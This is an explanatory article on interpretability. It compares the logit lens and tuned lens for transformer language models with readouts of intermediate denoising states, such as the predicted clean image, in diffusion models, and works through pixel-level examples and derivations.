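# Decoding Intermediate Diffusion States Compared with the Logit Lens in Language Models

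## What do the logit lens and a decoded denoising step show?

A transformer language model, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, predicts the next piece of a text by passing numbers through a stack of layers. An image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps until a picture is left. Both produce intermediate states, which are long lists of numbers that people can't interpret by looking at them. A readout is any procedure that turns such a state into something a person can read, such as a list of likely words or a picture. The best-known readout for language models is the logit lens, which turns the state at each layer into a guess at the next word. For diffusion models, a common readout is the predicted clean image, an estimate of the finished picture that can be computed at every step. Published examples of both readouts go back to 2020.

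### The language model, layer by layer

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its largest version turns each token of the input into a vector of 1,600 numbers, and 48 layers then work on that vector one after the other. Each layer computes a correction and adds it to what is already there:

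h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l)

Here h_l is the vector that arrives at layer l, and F_l(h_l) is the correction. (The layer also uses the vectors of the preceding tokens, which the formula omits.) Each token has its own running vector, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector to a standard size (LayerNorm) and multiplies it by a matrix W_U, the unembedding. This produces 50,257 scores, called logits, one for every token in the vocabulary. A standard function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

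Because the layers only ever add, the final scores depend on the vector at any layer l in a simple way. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write it out as follows:

logits = LayerNorm(h_l + all corrections still to come) W_U

The logit lens drops the corrections still to come:

LogitLens(h_l) = LayerNorm(h_l) W_U

The logit lens gives the output that the model would produce if every remaining layer added nothing. It needs no training because it uses the model's own unembedding matrix, W_U. After the last layer, no layers remain, so the lens matches the model's output exactly.

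The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*. The test text was the abstract of the paper that announced GPT-3, which describes "an autoregressive language model" with 175 billion parameters. After the fragment "aut", the lens first gives "oreceptor" (autoreceptor is a neuroscience term) and in later layers settles on the correct "oregressive". After "175", it gives "million" for several layers and then a comma, but the text continues with "billion". The lens's predictions converge on the model's final output whether or not that output matches the text.

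*interpreting GPT* reports that the guesses generally start as nonsense in the very early layers, then become words of the right part of speech or register, and then improve, though some of these phases are sometimes missing. By the middle layers, the eventual top guess usually ranks high already. Nothing in training forces the middle vectors to make sense under W_U. The post says they do because the structure is additive, so a layer can easily leave the vector's coordinates as they were.

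The lens works less well on one of the post's examples, where the text contains the phrase "when people say plasma" and then repeats it up to the last word. GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma" the second time, but the lens shows the word only in the very last layers. Some trace of it must have been available earlier for the model to copy it. The post concludes only that the lens extracts one kind of information and that the vectors probably hold other kinds. The lens works much worse on several later models, so Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens, which adds a trained correction for each layer.

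### The diffusion model, step by step

The recipe that most image diffusion models descend from is that of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Training begins by spoiling pictures. Take a clean image x_0, rescale its pixel values from the usual 0 to 255 so that they lie between −1 and 1, and mix in noise:

x_t = α_t x_0 + σ_t ε

ε is an array the same size as the image, filled with random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The number α_t sets how much of the image is kept, and σ_t sets how much noise is added. This mixing is called the forward process. Ho and colleagues use 1,000 noise levels and choose α_t and σ_t so that their squares always sum to 1. At level 1, the noise shifts a typical pixel by about one grey value out of 255. At level 1,000, the image's weight α_t is less than one percent.

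Given the noisy image x_t and the noise level t, the network outputs ε̂, an estimate of the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between ε̂ and the noise actually added, over random images and noise levels. The network uses the same weights at every noise level.

An estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the image, because the mixing equation has only one unknown left:

x̂0 = (x_t − σ_t ε̂) / α_t

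A decoded denoising step shows the predicted clean image. In *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota and Bau (2025) describe this as the image produced by reusing the current noise estimate for all the remaining steps, without running the network again.

Li and He (2025) note in *Back to Basics* that diffusion models today commonly predict either noise or a velocity, which they define as the clean image minus the noise. They argue for networks that output the clean image directly, because real images occupy a small part of the space of all pixel arrays, while noise fills the whole space. Algebraically, the choice matters little for a readout, because x̂0 can be calculated from x_t and any one of these quantities. *Foundations of Diffusion Models in General State Spaces* (2025) lists the conversions, including the formula above.

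Generation runs the process in reverse. A procedure called the sampler draws an array of pure noise, gives it to the network, uses the output to compute a slightly less noisy array, and repeats these last two steps until no noise is left. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop as alternating between estimating the clean image from the current state and using that estimate to draw a less noisy state.

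Three things inside this loop are easy to confuse. The noisy state, x_t, is the array that one step passes to the next. The predicted clean image, x̂0, is an array of the same size that the sampler recomputes at every step. The activations are the hidden vectors that the network computes within a single step.

### One pixel

A calculation for one pixel shows how far the noisy state and the predicted clean image can lie apart. Suppose that the sampler is at a level where α = 0.6 and σ = 0.8, so that noise outweighs image. The pixel stands at −0.60, which on the 0 to 255 scale is a dark grey of 51. The network estimates the noise in this pixel at −1.20. Then

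x̂0 = (−0.60 − 0.8 × (−1.20)) / 0.6 = 0.36 / 0.6 = 0.60

or 204 on the usual scale, a light grey. A viewer who displays the noisy state gets a dark pixel, and a viewer who displays the prediction gets a light one.

For the next state the sampler mixes the prediction and the estimated noise again, in the proportions of the next level. This is the rule of Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, in its simplest form:

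x_next = α_next x̂0 + σ_next ε̂

With α_next = 0.8 and σ_next = 0.6, the new state is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.6 × (−1.20) = −0.24. The network then runs on this state. If it returned −1.20 again, x̂0 would still be 0.60, but in this example it returns −1.10. The table shows the pixel's values through the final step, with grey values in brackets.

| | α | σ | Noisy state | Noise estimate | Predicted clean pixel |
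|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.60 (51) | −1.20 | 0.60 (204) |
| Second step | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.24 (97) | −1.10 | 0.525 (194) |
| Finished image | 1 | 0 | 0.525 (194) | none | 0.525 (194) |

The noisy state travels a long way, from dark to light. The prediction starts near its final value and moves a little. When σ reaches zero the two coincide, much as the logit lens coincides with the model's output after the last layer. (A real sampler takes more and smaller steps, and the network's answer for each pixel depends on all the other pixels too.)

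The formula also makes early predictions sensitive to errors in the noise estimate ε̂, because it multiplies them by σ/α when computing x̂0. In the first row of the table that factor is 1.33, so an error of 0.1 in ε̂ changes the predicted pixel by 0.13. At the first of the 1,000 noise levels used by Ho and colleagues, the factor is above 150.

### Samplers with and without fresh noise

The rule used for the pixel adds no randomness of its own. The full rule of Song and colleagues has a third term. With s for the amount of fresh noise and z for a new random draw, it reads:

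x_next = α_next x̂0 + √(σ_next² − s²) ε̂ + s z

Setting s to zero makes the sampler deterministic, so the starting noise and the prompt fix the finished image. A larger s makes it stochastic, and one particular value gives the original procedure of Ho and colleagues, which adds fresh noise at every step except the last. The same trained network works with all these settings.

For the pixel above, that value of s is about 0.50, so the next state is 0.075 + 0.50 z. A draw of z = 1 puts the pixel at about 0.57 and a draw of z = −1 puts it at about −0.42, even though x̂0 was 0.60 at the previous step in both runs. A noisy state therefore determines a single finished image, its endpoint, only when the sampler is deterministic. A readout can then be right or wrong about that endpoint, just as the logit lens can be right or wrong about the token that the last layer will rank highest.

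Song and colleagues mainly wanted to make sampling faster. Their sampler can skip most of the 1,000 levels, and they report that it produces good images 10 to 50 times faster in wall-clock time. They also found that runs of different lengths from the same starting noise end in images with similar high-level features, which is not true of the original stochastic sampler. The user can therefore choose the number of steps in a diffusion run, whereas GPT-2 has a fixed 48 layers.

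### Prompts, latents and the image decoder

A separate text encoder processes the prompt, and the layers of the denoising network take in its output at every step. Most systems strengthen the prompt's influence with guidance. The sampler obtains one noise estimate with the prompt and one without it, then moves from the unprompted estimate in the direction of the prompted one. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, get both estimates from a single network by sometimes feeding it an empty condition. At a guidance strength of zero the prompt has no effect, and above one the sampler overshoots the prompted estimate, as the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) explains. With guidance, the ε̂ in the formula for x̂0 is usually this exaggerated mixture of the two estimates, so the predicted image is exaggerated too.

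The arrays described so far have been noisy pictures, but most current systems denoise compressed arrays called latents. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first train an encoder that compresses an image into a latent and an image decoder that restores the image from it. They then freeze both networks and train the diffusion model only on latents, which saves a great deal of computing. They tried shrinking each side of the image by factors from 1 (no compression) to 32. At a factor of 8, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells. After the denoising loop finishes, one pass through the decoder turns the clean latent into pixels.

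Li and He, who prefer to avoid latents, concede that latent diffusion has become the default. Some image generators that don't use diffusion also rely on the same kind of decoder. *PiD* (2026), a paper on faster decoders, lists several that produce their latents piece by piece, much as a language model produces tokens.

In latent diffusion, the formula for x̂0 applies to latents unchanged (many papers then write z_t for the noisy state), but it gives a predicted clean latent, which has to be decoded before it can be viewed as an image. Decoding the noisy latent directly gives a different picture. The decoder was trained on the latents of real images, so neither input is quite what it was trained to decode, and the noisy latent is the poorer match.

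### A decoded step

Gandikota and Bau give an example with SDXL, an openly available latent diffusion model. Given a prompt for a dog and a cat sitting on a sofa, the model produced an image with only a dog. But the predicted clean image at an intermediate step, which they label T = 10, has what looks like the face of a cat. They take this as a sign that the model was generating a cat and then removed it. The picture shows that the estimate at that step contained cat-like shapes. It is harder to tell from one image whether the later steps removed a cat or only resolved an ambiguous patch into something else.

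The same paper displays both the noisy states and x̂0 to study distilled models, which are copies of a diffusion model retrained to finish in a handful of steps. These models tend to produce rather similar images from different starting noise. When Gandikota and Bau display the noisy states, the original and distilled models look much alike. The difference becomes visible in x̂0, where the distilled models have the layout of the final image after a single step. The original needs about 30 percent of its steps to get as far, by a measure of visual similarity averaged over a large set of prompts.

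Ho and colleagues printed rows of x̂0 predictions over the course of generation and observed that "Large scale image features appear first and details appear last". The first predictions in each row are blurred because the best available estimate at high noise is an average over many possible images.

Diffusion papers number steps in different directions, so readers need to know the direction to interpret a label like T = 10. Ho and colleagues start generation at step 1,000 and count down to 0, while Li and He call pure noise t = 0 and the finished image t = 1. Layer numbers in a language model always increase from the input. Here, an "early" step means one near the start of generation, where the noise level is high, regardless of how the steps are numbered.

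*Lenses*, a teaching chapter on these methods (Goswami and Bompilwar, 2024), explains that the tool called Diffusion Lens, despite its name, reads the layers of the text encoder. Bompilwar remarks there that he would have liked a look at the diffusion part, where the image takes shape.

The predicted clean image provides that look, and it is easy to read the way people read the logit lens. "Oreceptor" turns into "oregressive" in the logit lens, much as a grey blur turns into a dog in the predicted images. Both sequences sharpen into the output and seem to show how the model arrived there, but for the logit lens that impression has turned out to be unreliable in several specific ways. Do the two readouts fail in the same ways?

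## Which diffusion readout corresponds to which lens?

Recent papers explain the logit lens in two ways. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it as the token the model would choose if it had to commit at the current layer. *What do your logits know?* (2026) explains it as the model's prediction if later layers add nothing more to the residual stream. Both explanations lead to the same calculation in a language model, but they lead to different images in a diffusion model. The noisy state stays as it is if the sampler adds nothing more, whereas the predicted clean image is the better answer if the sampler has to commit early.

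### Stopping at the noisy state

The logit lens drops the corrections that the remaining layers would add. In a diffusion model, the finished image equals the current noisy state, x_t, plus the changes that the remaining sampling steps will make. The strict counterpart of the logit lens drops those changes by stopping the sampler and displaying x_t or, in a latent model, running z_t through the image decoder. Early in a run, the resulting picture is mostly noise.

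The strict counterpart also depends on a choice of scale. Some papers track x_t, and others track x_t/α_t, which undoes the shrinking of the image in the forward process. With nothing added, the pixel from the earlier worked example is −0.60 (dark grey) on the first scale and −0.60/0.6 = −1.00 (black) on the second. The logit lens mostly avoids this ambiguity because LayerNorm brings every hidden vector to a standard size before the unembedding, whereas a sampler has no such normalisation at its end.

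### Reusing one noise estimate

Gandikota and Bau describe the predicted clean image as the result of reusing one noise estimate. They called it DT-Visualization (for "Diffusion Target") in their 2025 preprint, but the version published in 2026 drops the name. Their description matches the one-step formula for x̂0 exactly if the sampler is deterministic.

Write r for σ/α, the ratio of noise to image. The formula for x̂0, rearranged, and the deterministic rule for the next state are:

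x_t = α_t x̂0 + σ_t ε̂

x_next = α_next x̂0 + σ_next ε̂

Divide each line by its own α and subtract the first from the second:

x_next/α_next = x_t/α_t + (r_next − r_t) ε̂

Song and colleagues write their rule in this form and note that it resembles Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation numerically. Euler's method computes a direction, takes a straight step along it, and repeats. Here the direction is ε̂, and the step length is the change in r.

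Now keep ε̂ fixed for the rest of the run. The next step adds (r_next2 − r_next) ε̂, the one after it adds (r_next3 − r_next2) ε̂, and so on. In the total, every intermediate r appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the first and the last remain. At the end of the run σ is 0 and α is 1, so the last r is 0:

x_final = x_t/α_t − r_t ε̂ = (x_t − σ_t ε̂)/α_t = x̂0

The number and spacing of the skipped steps make no difference. For the example pixel, x_t/α_t starts at −1.00, and r falls from 1.33 to 0.75 and then to 0. With ε̂ fixed at −1.20, the two steps add 0.70 and 0.90, so the pixel ends at 0.60, the same x̂0 that the one-step formula gave at the start.

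The same algebra shows that an ordinary step moves the rescaled state part of the way towards the current x̂0. The pixel goes from −1.00 to −0.30 in its first step, which is 44 percent of the distance to 0.60. Going the whole distance at once gives the predicted clean image, which *Geometric Regularity in Deterministic Sampling Dynamics of Diffusion-based Generative Models* (2025) describes as a single Euler step from the current state to zero noise.

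Models that work with a velocity give the same result. In Li and He's sampler, where t rises from 0 to 1, the velocity is (x̂0 − x_t)/(1 − t). A single step over the remaining time adds (1 − t) times this velocity to x_t, which gives x̂0.

The derivation fails for a sampler that adds fresh noise. If the example pixel follows the original rule of Ho and colleagues, with ε̂ fixed at −1.20 and the random draw left out, it ends at 0.99, almost white. The first step removes much of the old noise because new noise is meant to replace it, and the second step subtracts the old noise again as if it were still there. One can still compute x̂0 at every step, but it no longer equals the outcome of a run with a fixed noise estimate.

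The preprint by Gandikota and Bau contains a similar slip. It proposes to reach x̂0 by repeating a single-step rule that differs from the deterministic rule above. With a fixed noise estimate, that rule also subtracts too much and would put the pixel at 1.22, beyond white. The preprint's one-step formula for the picture itself is correct.

### How much the predicted image skips

The predicted clean image skips much less than the logit lens does. It requires a full run of the denoising network, through every layer, on the current noisy state, and skips only the later runs.

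Some readouts of language models also run a part of the network before they decode. Belrose and colleagues describe an extension of the logit lens that keeps the last layer:

LayerNorm(h_l + F_L(h_l)) W_U

Here F_L is the last layer's correction, computed directly from the middle vector h_l. nostalgebraist proposed this readout in 2021 for GPT-Neo, a family of models on which the plain lens fails, and it helped only partly. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) examines Huginn, a language model that passes its hidden vectors through the same block of layers repeatedly. Two further layers, called the coda, then prepare the result for the unembedding. The paper applies both the plain logit lens and a "coda lens", which runs the two coda layers first, to the intermediate vectors. The coda lens is more similar to x̂0 than the plain lens is, because both the coda lens and x̂0 pass an intermediate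 state through a trained part of the model that normally processes such states or similar ones.

*A Geometric Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2023) tests a procedure called ODE-Jump, which stops a deterministic sampling run partway and outputs x̂0 as the finished image. The paper measures quality with FID, a statistical distance between a set of generated images and a set of real ones, where lower is better. In one case, jumping from the noisy state to x̂0 lowered the FID from 85.8 to 11.4. The results looked comparable to the images from the full run, which needed 79 network evaluations. Because FID compares whole sets of images, it doesn't measure how closely each x̂0 matched the endpoint of its own run.

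The same paper finds that the noisy states follow an almost straight path while the predictions follow a bent one. The derivation above explains the difference. If ε̂ never changed, the rescaled states would move in a straight line and x̂0 would stay where it was. The prediction moves only when the sampler's direction changes. At an early step the prediction is far from the current state, so a slight change of direction moves it a lot, by the same factor σ/α that magnifies errors in ε̂. A row of x̂0 pictures therefore mostly shows magnified corrections to the sampler's direction.

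### Completing the run

A third readout runs all the remaining sampling steps from a noisy state and shows the result. With a deterministic sampler, this is uninformative because every state along a run leads to the same final picture. Likewise, running the remaining layers of GPT-2 from any middle layer only reproduces the model's output.

Completing the same noisy state several times with fresh noise produces different images, and the features they share show which parts of the image the state already determines. Neither x_t nor a single x̂0 shows this directly. Ho and colleagues ran this comparison with a model of celebrity faces. Completions from a state with little noise shared everything except fine details, while those from a state with a lot of noise shared only large-scale features.

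### Layer depth and denoising time

The three readouts so far all follow denoising time, from one run of the network to the next. Each run also passes through the denoiser's layers, so a diffusion model has a second axis, layer depth. GPT-2 has only the depth axis when it predicts a single token. The literal counterpart of the logit lens therefore stays within one denoising step and sends a middle layer's activations straight to the output head, the last stage of the denoiser.

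*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) uses a "Diffusion Logit Lens" on text diffusion models, which start from corrupted or blanked-out text and restore the tokens over many steps. The lens applies the unembedding to every layer at every denoising step. The score is the share of token positions where the lens's token already matches the finished text. For the model SEDD, 13 layers and 256 steps give 3,328 readings per position. The experiment covers 200 generated samples.

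SEDD and one other model in the study, MDLM, differ from GPT-2 in taking the noise level as an extra input. Their output heads use it to adjust the final normalisation, so the paper runs the lens on these two models both with and without that adjustment.

Image denoisers complicate the hidden-layer readout further. The output head emits whatever the training asked for, which may be noise, a velocity or, in Li and He's design, the clean image itself. If it emits noise, one has to convert the result with the formula for x̂0, and the formula puts the noisy state into the picture. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022) builds such a mixture into the denoiser itself:

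D(x; σ) = c_skip(σ) x + c_out(σ) F(c_in(σ) x; c_noise(σ))

F is the network's layers, D is the denoised image, and the four c's depend only on the noise level. Even if an early layer contained nothing useful, a readout through this formula would still show a scaled copy of the noisy input. A faint shape in an early-layer picture may therefore come from that copy rather than from the layers. A careful comparison would show c_skip(σ) x alone next to the picture.

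Many image denoisers, including the one by Ho and colleagues, are U-Nets, which shrink the array in their middle layers and then enlarge it again, so the middle activations have the wrong shape for the output head. Transformer denoisers, such as PixArt-Alpha, usually keep the same shape throughout and suit this readout better.

The "Diffusion Lens", which Toker and colleagues introduced in 2024, lies on neither axis. It normalises the text encoder's intermediate vectors and then generates a complete image from them, as *Decoding Vision Transformers* (Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) explains.

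The table compares the four diffusion readouts. In pixel models, the image decoder drops out of every row.

| Readout | What it skips | Decoder | Did training cover such inputs? | Nearest language-model readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw noisy state | All remaining steps | Image decoder | No, the image decoder learned from clean latents | Logit lens |
| Predicted clean image | All later runs of the network | The whole denoiser and the formula for x̂0, then the image decoder | Denoiser: yes, at every noise level. Image decoder: only roughly | Coda lens |
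| Completed sample | Nothing | All remaining steps, then the image decoder | Yes, or nearly | The model's own output |
| Hidden layer of the denoiser | The remaining layers of this run and all later runs | Output head and conversion to x̂0, then the image decoder | No, the output head learned from the last layer only | Logit lens, within one step |

Even the "yes" entries are approximate, because the denoiser trains on real images with added noise but during generation works on states it helped produce.

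### Where the correspondence breaks

The logit lens has counterparts in the first and last rows. The predicted clean image, which people usually compare with the logit lens, matches it less well than either. Some of the mismatch comes from how the two kinds of model are built.

Each of GPT-2's layers has its own weights, while a denoiser shares one set across all noise levels. In GPT-2, nothing outside the model prescribes how layer 20 should encode its content, as long as the later layers can use it. The mixing formula of the forward process prescribes what a noisy state looks like at every level. Different networks can therefore work on the same state, and Gandikota and Bau make use of this when they run the first step with the original SDXL and the rest with a distilled copy. (Huginn is a partial exception among language models, since it reuses one block of layers.)

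Training also scores a denoiser's estimates at every noise level, while a language model is usually scored only on the output of its last layer. The denoiser has therefore been trained to produce its predicted clean image, whereas a logit lens reading at layer 20 is a by-product of training the model's final output.

Ho and colleagues also measured how good that answer is. They imagined a receiver who gets the noisy states of a test image one after another and estimates the image each time with the formula for x̂0. The error fell steeply while the receiver had few bits of information, and it ended at 0.95 on the 0 to 255 scale. More than half of the information needed to reproduce an image exactly described differences that people can't see. For the logit lens, one can measure how well the middle layers' predictions agree with the model's final output, but the model wasn't trained to make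 them agree.

The sampler computes each next state from x̂0, so a change in that prediction changes the rest of the run. The logit lens's output does not affect later layers, because GPT-2 computes its next layer from h_l rather than from the list of tokens the lens produces.

The two readouts also differ in form. The logit lens gives a probability for every token, so it can list two equally likely tokens at 50 percent each. *PatchLens* describes the usual display as a grid that shows the most probable token in each cell with one number beside it, such as its probability, its rank or the entropy (how widely probability is spread over the vocabulary). The predicted clean image has one value per pixel and no measure of confidence. If a pixel is equally likely to end at −0.60 or 0.60, the best single estimate by squared error is 0, a mid-grey that appears in neither finished image.

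This last difference comes mostly from the type of output rather than diffusion itself, since text diffusion models give a probability for every token at every step. To see the range of possible images, a viewer has to complete the same noisy state several times with fresh noise. Ten completions from the start of a 50-step run take 500 denoising steps, while computing x̂0 takes one.

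## How does the logit lens mislead, and what does the tuned lens correct?

The logit lens reads a middle layer's vector with a matrix that was trained for the last layer, so the result makes sense only if both layers use the same directions for the same content. GPT-2 comes close enough for the readings to look sensible, and in 2020 they suggested an account of how such models treat their input. Later measurements on other models showed that some of what the lens displays is an artifact of the lens.

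### The vanishing input

GPT-2's vector for each token starts as an encoding of that token and must end as a prediction of the next one. When nostalgebraist decoded the vector at each layer, the results went from nonsense to shallow guesses to better ones, and the input token almost never appeared among them. If the vector changed gradually from input to output, one would expect the early layers to look like the input. *interpreting GPT* infers that the model instead converts its input into a rough prediction at once and refines it in the remaining layers.

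The evidence was a comparison by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution, q, departs from another, p:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log2( p(v) / q(v) )

The sum runs over all tokens v. It is zero when the two distributions agree and large when tokens likely under p are unlikely under q. By this measure, the reading after the first layer was already more like the final output than like the input.

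A commenter called Gurkenglas pointed out that KL divergence isn't a distance. Swapping p and q changes the result, so a steep drop on the plot doesn't necessarily mean a large change. nostalgebraist then added plots that measured the divergence from the input instead, and these showed a far smaller jump after the first layer. Input tokens also often stayed at ranks in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high for such a large vocabulary. The first "plasma" in the "plasma" text kept a notably good rank, which may be related to how later layers copy it, but "G" and "PT" in the GPT-3 abstract did not. An input token's disappearance from the top predictions therefore doesn't mean that the vector has lost it.

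The post also gives a counterexample to its own method. A model could perform exactly GPT-2's computation, except that every layer first rotates the vector by some arbitrary amount and then works in the rotated coordinates. The rotation would destroy no information and leave the model's output unchanged, but the middle vectors would no longer make sense when decoded with the unembedding matrix.

The logit lens can give a clear but wrong answer, which is more misleading than gibberish. In a made-up model with two tokens, each vector holds a score for "cat" followed by a score for "dog", so the lens decodes (3, 1) as "cat". If a middle layer stores the same content turned by 90 degrees, the vector becomes (−1, 3), and the lens decodes it as "dog". Later layers turn the vector back, and the model outputs "cat". Someone watching the readings would wrongly conclude that the model had changed its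 answer.

GPT-2 mostly avoids this, and nostalgebraist attributes that to weight decay as well as the additive structure. Weight decay is a training penalty that grows with the square of each weight. Ten changes of 0.1 add a tenth as much penalty as one change of 1, so training favours many small changes over a few large ones. Weight decay and the additive structure create only tendencies, and neither explains why the input fades so abruptly. The post also considers whether the input token might be preserved as a guess at what usually follows it. If so, the earliest readings should look like guesses made without context, but just as often they are odd words such as "Garland".

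### Other models, other readings

Belrose and colleagues applied the lens to models released after the post. On EleutherAI's open model GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even in the extended version that keeps the last layer. It also worked poorly on the multilingual model BLOOM and Meta's small model OPT 125M, where its top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers.

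That is the reverse of what the lens showed on GPT-2. Someone who had studied only BLOOM would have concluded that language models retain their input through most of their layers. The models may really differ, but we can't tell from the lens, because the kind of information it extracts varies by model and layer. A reading can reflect a prediction in one place and the input in another, and both appear as a word with a probability.

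### Four to five bits of bias

A lens can also give plausible words in the wrong proportions. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large sample of text. They compared p(v), the average that the model's last layer gives to token v, with q_l(v), the average that the lens gives it at layer l. The lens is unbiased if the two are equal for every token, and D(p ‖ q_l) measures its bias. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens had a bias of about 4 to 5 bits.

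A bias of 4 bits means that the lens gives tokens 16 times less probability than the last layer does, on a geometric average weighted by how common the tokens are in the model's output. At 5 bits the factor is 32. For comparison, Belrose and colleagues computed the same quantity between the final outputs of two models from EleutherAI's Pythia family, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, and found a difference of 0.0068 bits, a factor of about 1.005. The small model is much worse at predicting text, but unlike the lens on GPT-Neo, it gets the overall word frequencies almost exactly right.

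The average probability that the logit lens gives a token can differ between the middle layers and the last, which undermines the popular description of lens readings as a belief that the model updates layer by layer. Suppose the lens gives "the" an average probability of 1 percent at some middle layer, while the last layer gives it 4 percent. Anyone who knows these averages can predict, before seeing a text, that the probability of "the" will tend to rise. Rational beliefs can't change this predictably, because someone who expects future evidence to raise an estimate from 1 to 4 percent on average should already hold the estimate of 4 percent.

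Belrose and colleagues explain the bias with a bet. If the lens's probabilities set the price, a ticket that pays one dollar when the next token is "the" costs one cent. It returns four cents on average, provided that the last layer's average probability matches the text. If a gambler keeps buying these tickets, the expected profit grows without limit, even if the gambler knows nothing about the particular texts. The argument concerns the probabilities the lens displays, so it doesn't show that the model's own computation is incoherent. An unbiased lens wouldn't prove that the model has beliefs either, because a lens could get the averages right while being wrong about every single text.

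Separate evidence suggests that transformers work by gradual refinement, even if a biased lens is a poor tool for tracking it. Belrose and colleagues deleted single layers from Pythia 6.9B and found that losing the first layer did serious damage, while losing any other barely changed how well the model predicted text. They also compared each layer's correction with the direction that would most quickly reduce the prediction error. In every layer the two agreed in sign at least 95 percent of the time, though the agreement was weak (the cosine never exceeded 0.05 in size).

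### Outliers and drift

Two properties of the hidden vectors help explain why the lens fails. A few dimensions vary far more than the rest, and these outliers are unevenly spread over the layers. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4 and dominate the statistics from then on. Earlier research found that removing an outlier dimension can badly damage a model's performance. If the unembedding relies on one that hasn't yet appeared at a given layer, the lens may predict poorly there even though the layer holds useful information.

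The remaining coordinates also change from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues computed a covariance matrix for each layer, which records how much each coordinate varies across texts and which coordinates vary together. They compared layers using the cosine similarity of these matrices, which is 1 when the pattern is the same. With the two outliers removed, the similarity declined smoothly as the layers got farther apart, a change known as representational drift. The covariance often changed sharply at the last layer, so the logit lens decodes every earlier layer with an unembedding matrix fitted to what may be the least typical one.

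### From the logit lens to the tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects the logit lens in two steps. The first concerns the corrections still to come, which the logit lens sets to zero. Zero is a poor stand-in if the later layers add roughly the same thing to every text. Suppose that they always raise a certain coordinate by about 5. A vector without that 5 looks like nothing the unembedding normally receives. Belrose and colleagues therefore replace zero with a constant vector b_l, which training chooses separately for each layer:

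LayerNorm(h_l + b_l) W_U

The constant is the same for every text, so it can shift the lens towards the right overall frequencies, but it can't undo a rotation. In the two-token example, no fixed shift turns every rotated vector back into the original. A matrix can, and the one needed there maps (x, y) to (y, −x), which takes (−1, 3) back to (3, 1). The second step gives each layer such a matrix, A_l:

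TunedLens(h_l) = LayerNorm(A_l h_l + b_l) W_U

Belrose and colleagues call A_l and b_l together a translator. Training starts with A_l as the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. The translator is an affine map, so it can reverse any rotation, stretching or shift that is the same for all texts, but not one that varies from text to text. It also can't reproduce the nonlinear computation of the layers it skips.

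The tuned lens is small because it reuses the model's own unembedding. For the largest GPT-2, the matrix A_l has 1,600 × 1,600 entries, or 2.56 million, while a new unembedding would have about 80 million per layer. Belrose and colleagues found that training a new unembedding took considerably more steps and often gave worse predictions.

Their choice of training target matters more for interpretation. They train each translator to minimise D(p ‖ q), where p is the model's own final output and q is the lens's output, rather than to predict the word that actually comes next in the text. For example, GPT-2 predicts a comma after "175" in the GPT-3 abstract, although the text continues with "billion". Training on the actual next word would reward a lens for finding any trace of "billion" in the middle layers, even one that GPT-2 never uses. The lens's output would then mix what the model predicts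 with what the lens has learned by itself. Training on the model's output gives the lens no reward for predicting the text better than the model does.

Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of translators took under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. The tuned lens had much lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error, than the logit lens in every comparison. It was also much less biased on GPT-Neo-2.7B and gave readable predictions in early layers where the logit lens had failed. The logit lens therefore caused at least some of the "nonsense" phase in GPT-Neo. A translator fitted to LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, with at most a small loss in performance.

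Belrose and colleagues also used the translators to test the drift explanation. They applied one layer's translator to another layer's vectors and measured how much the prediction error rose, which they call the transfer penalty. In Pythia 12B, penalties were low between neighbouring layers, and their rank correlation with covariance similarity was −0.78. Layers with similar statistics can thus share a translator, as the explanation predicts. The correlation alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because distant layers probably differ in many ways at once. The asymmetry of the penalties is stronger evidence. Penalties were higher when a translator fitted with the outlier dimensions present was applied to a layer without them than in the reverse case. Distance between layers can't explain this difference, since it is the same in both directions.

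The choice of lens can change a study's conclusion. One way to estimate how hard an example is for a model is to count the layers until the top prediction stops changing. Belrose and colleagues compared that count with how late in training Pythia 12B settled on its answer to the same example. On QQP, a task about whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. With the logit lens, examples learned later appeared to need fewer layers. The tuned lens had the higher correlation on eight of eleven tasks.

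### Does the model use what the lens uses?

A trained decoder might pick up features that correlate with the output but play no part in producing it. Belrose and colleagues tested for this by changing the hidden vectors and comparing the effects on the lens and on the model.

They first looked for the directions that most influence the tuned lens, using a procedure they call causal basis extraction. It finds the direction whose erasure changes the lens's output the most, then repeats the search among directions at right angles to those already found. To erase a direction, they set the vector's component along it to its average over the data. Setting it to zero could create a vector unlike any the network normally handles, which would make it hard to tell how much of the change in output came from removing the information.

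They then erased the same directions from the model's own vectors and let the remaining layers run. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and on the model was 0.89. They found no direction that was influential in the lens but not in the model. However, erasing even the directions with the least influence on the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits, so the model is somewhat sensitive to content that hardly affects the lens.

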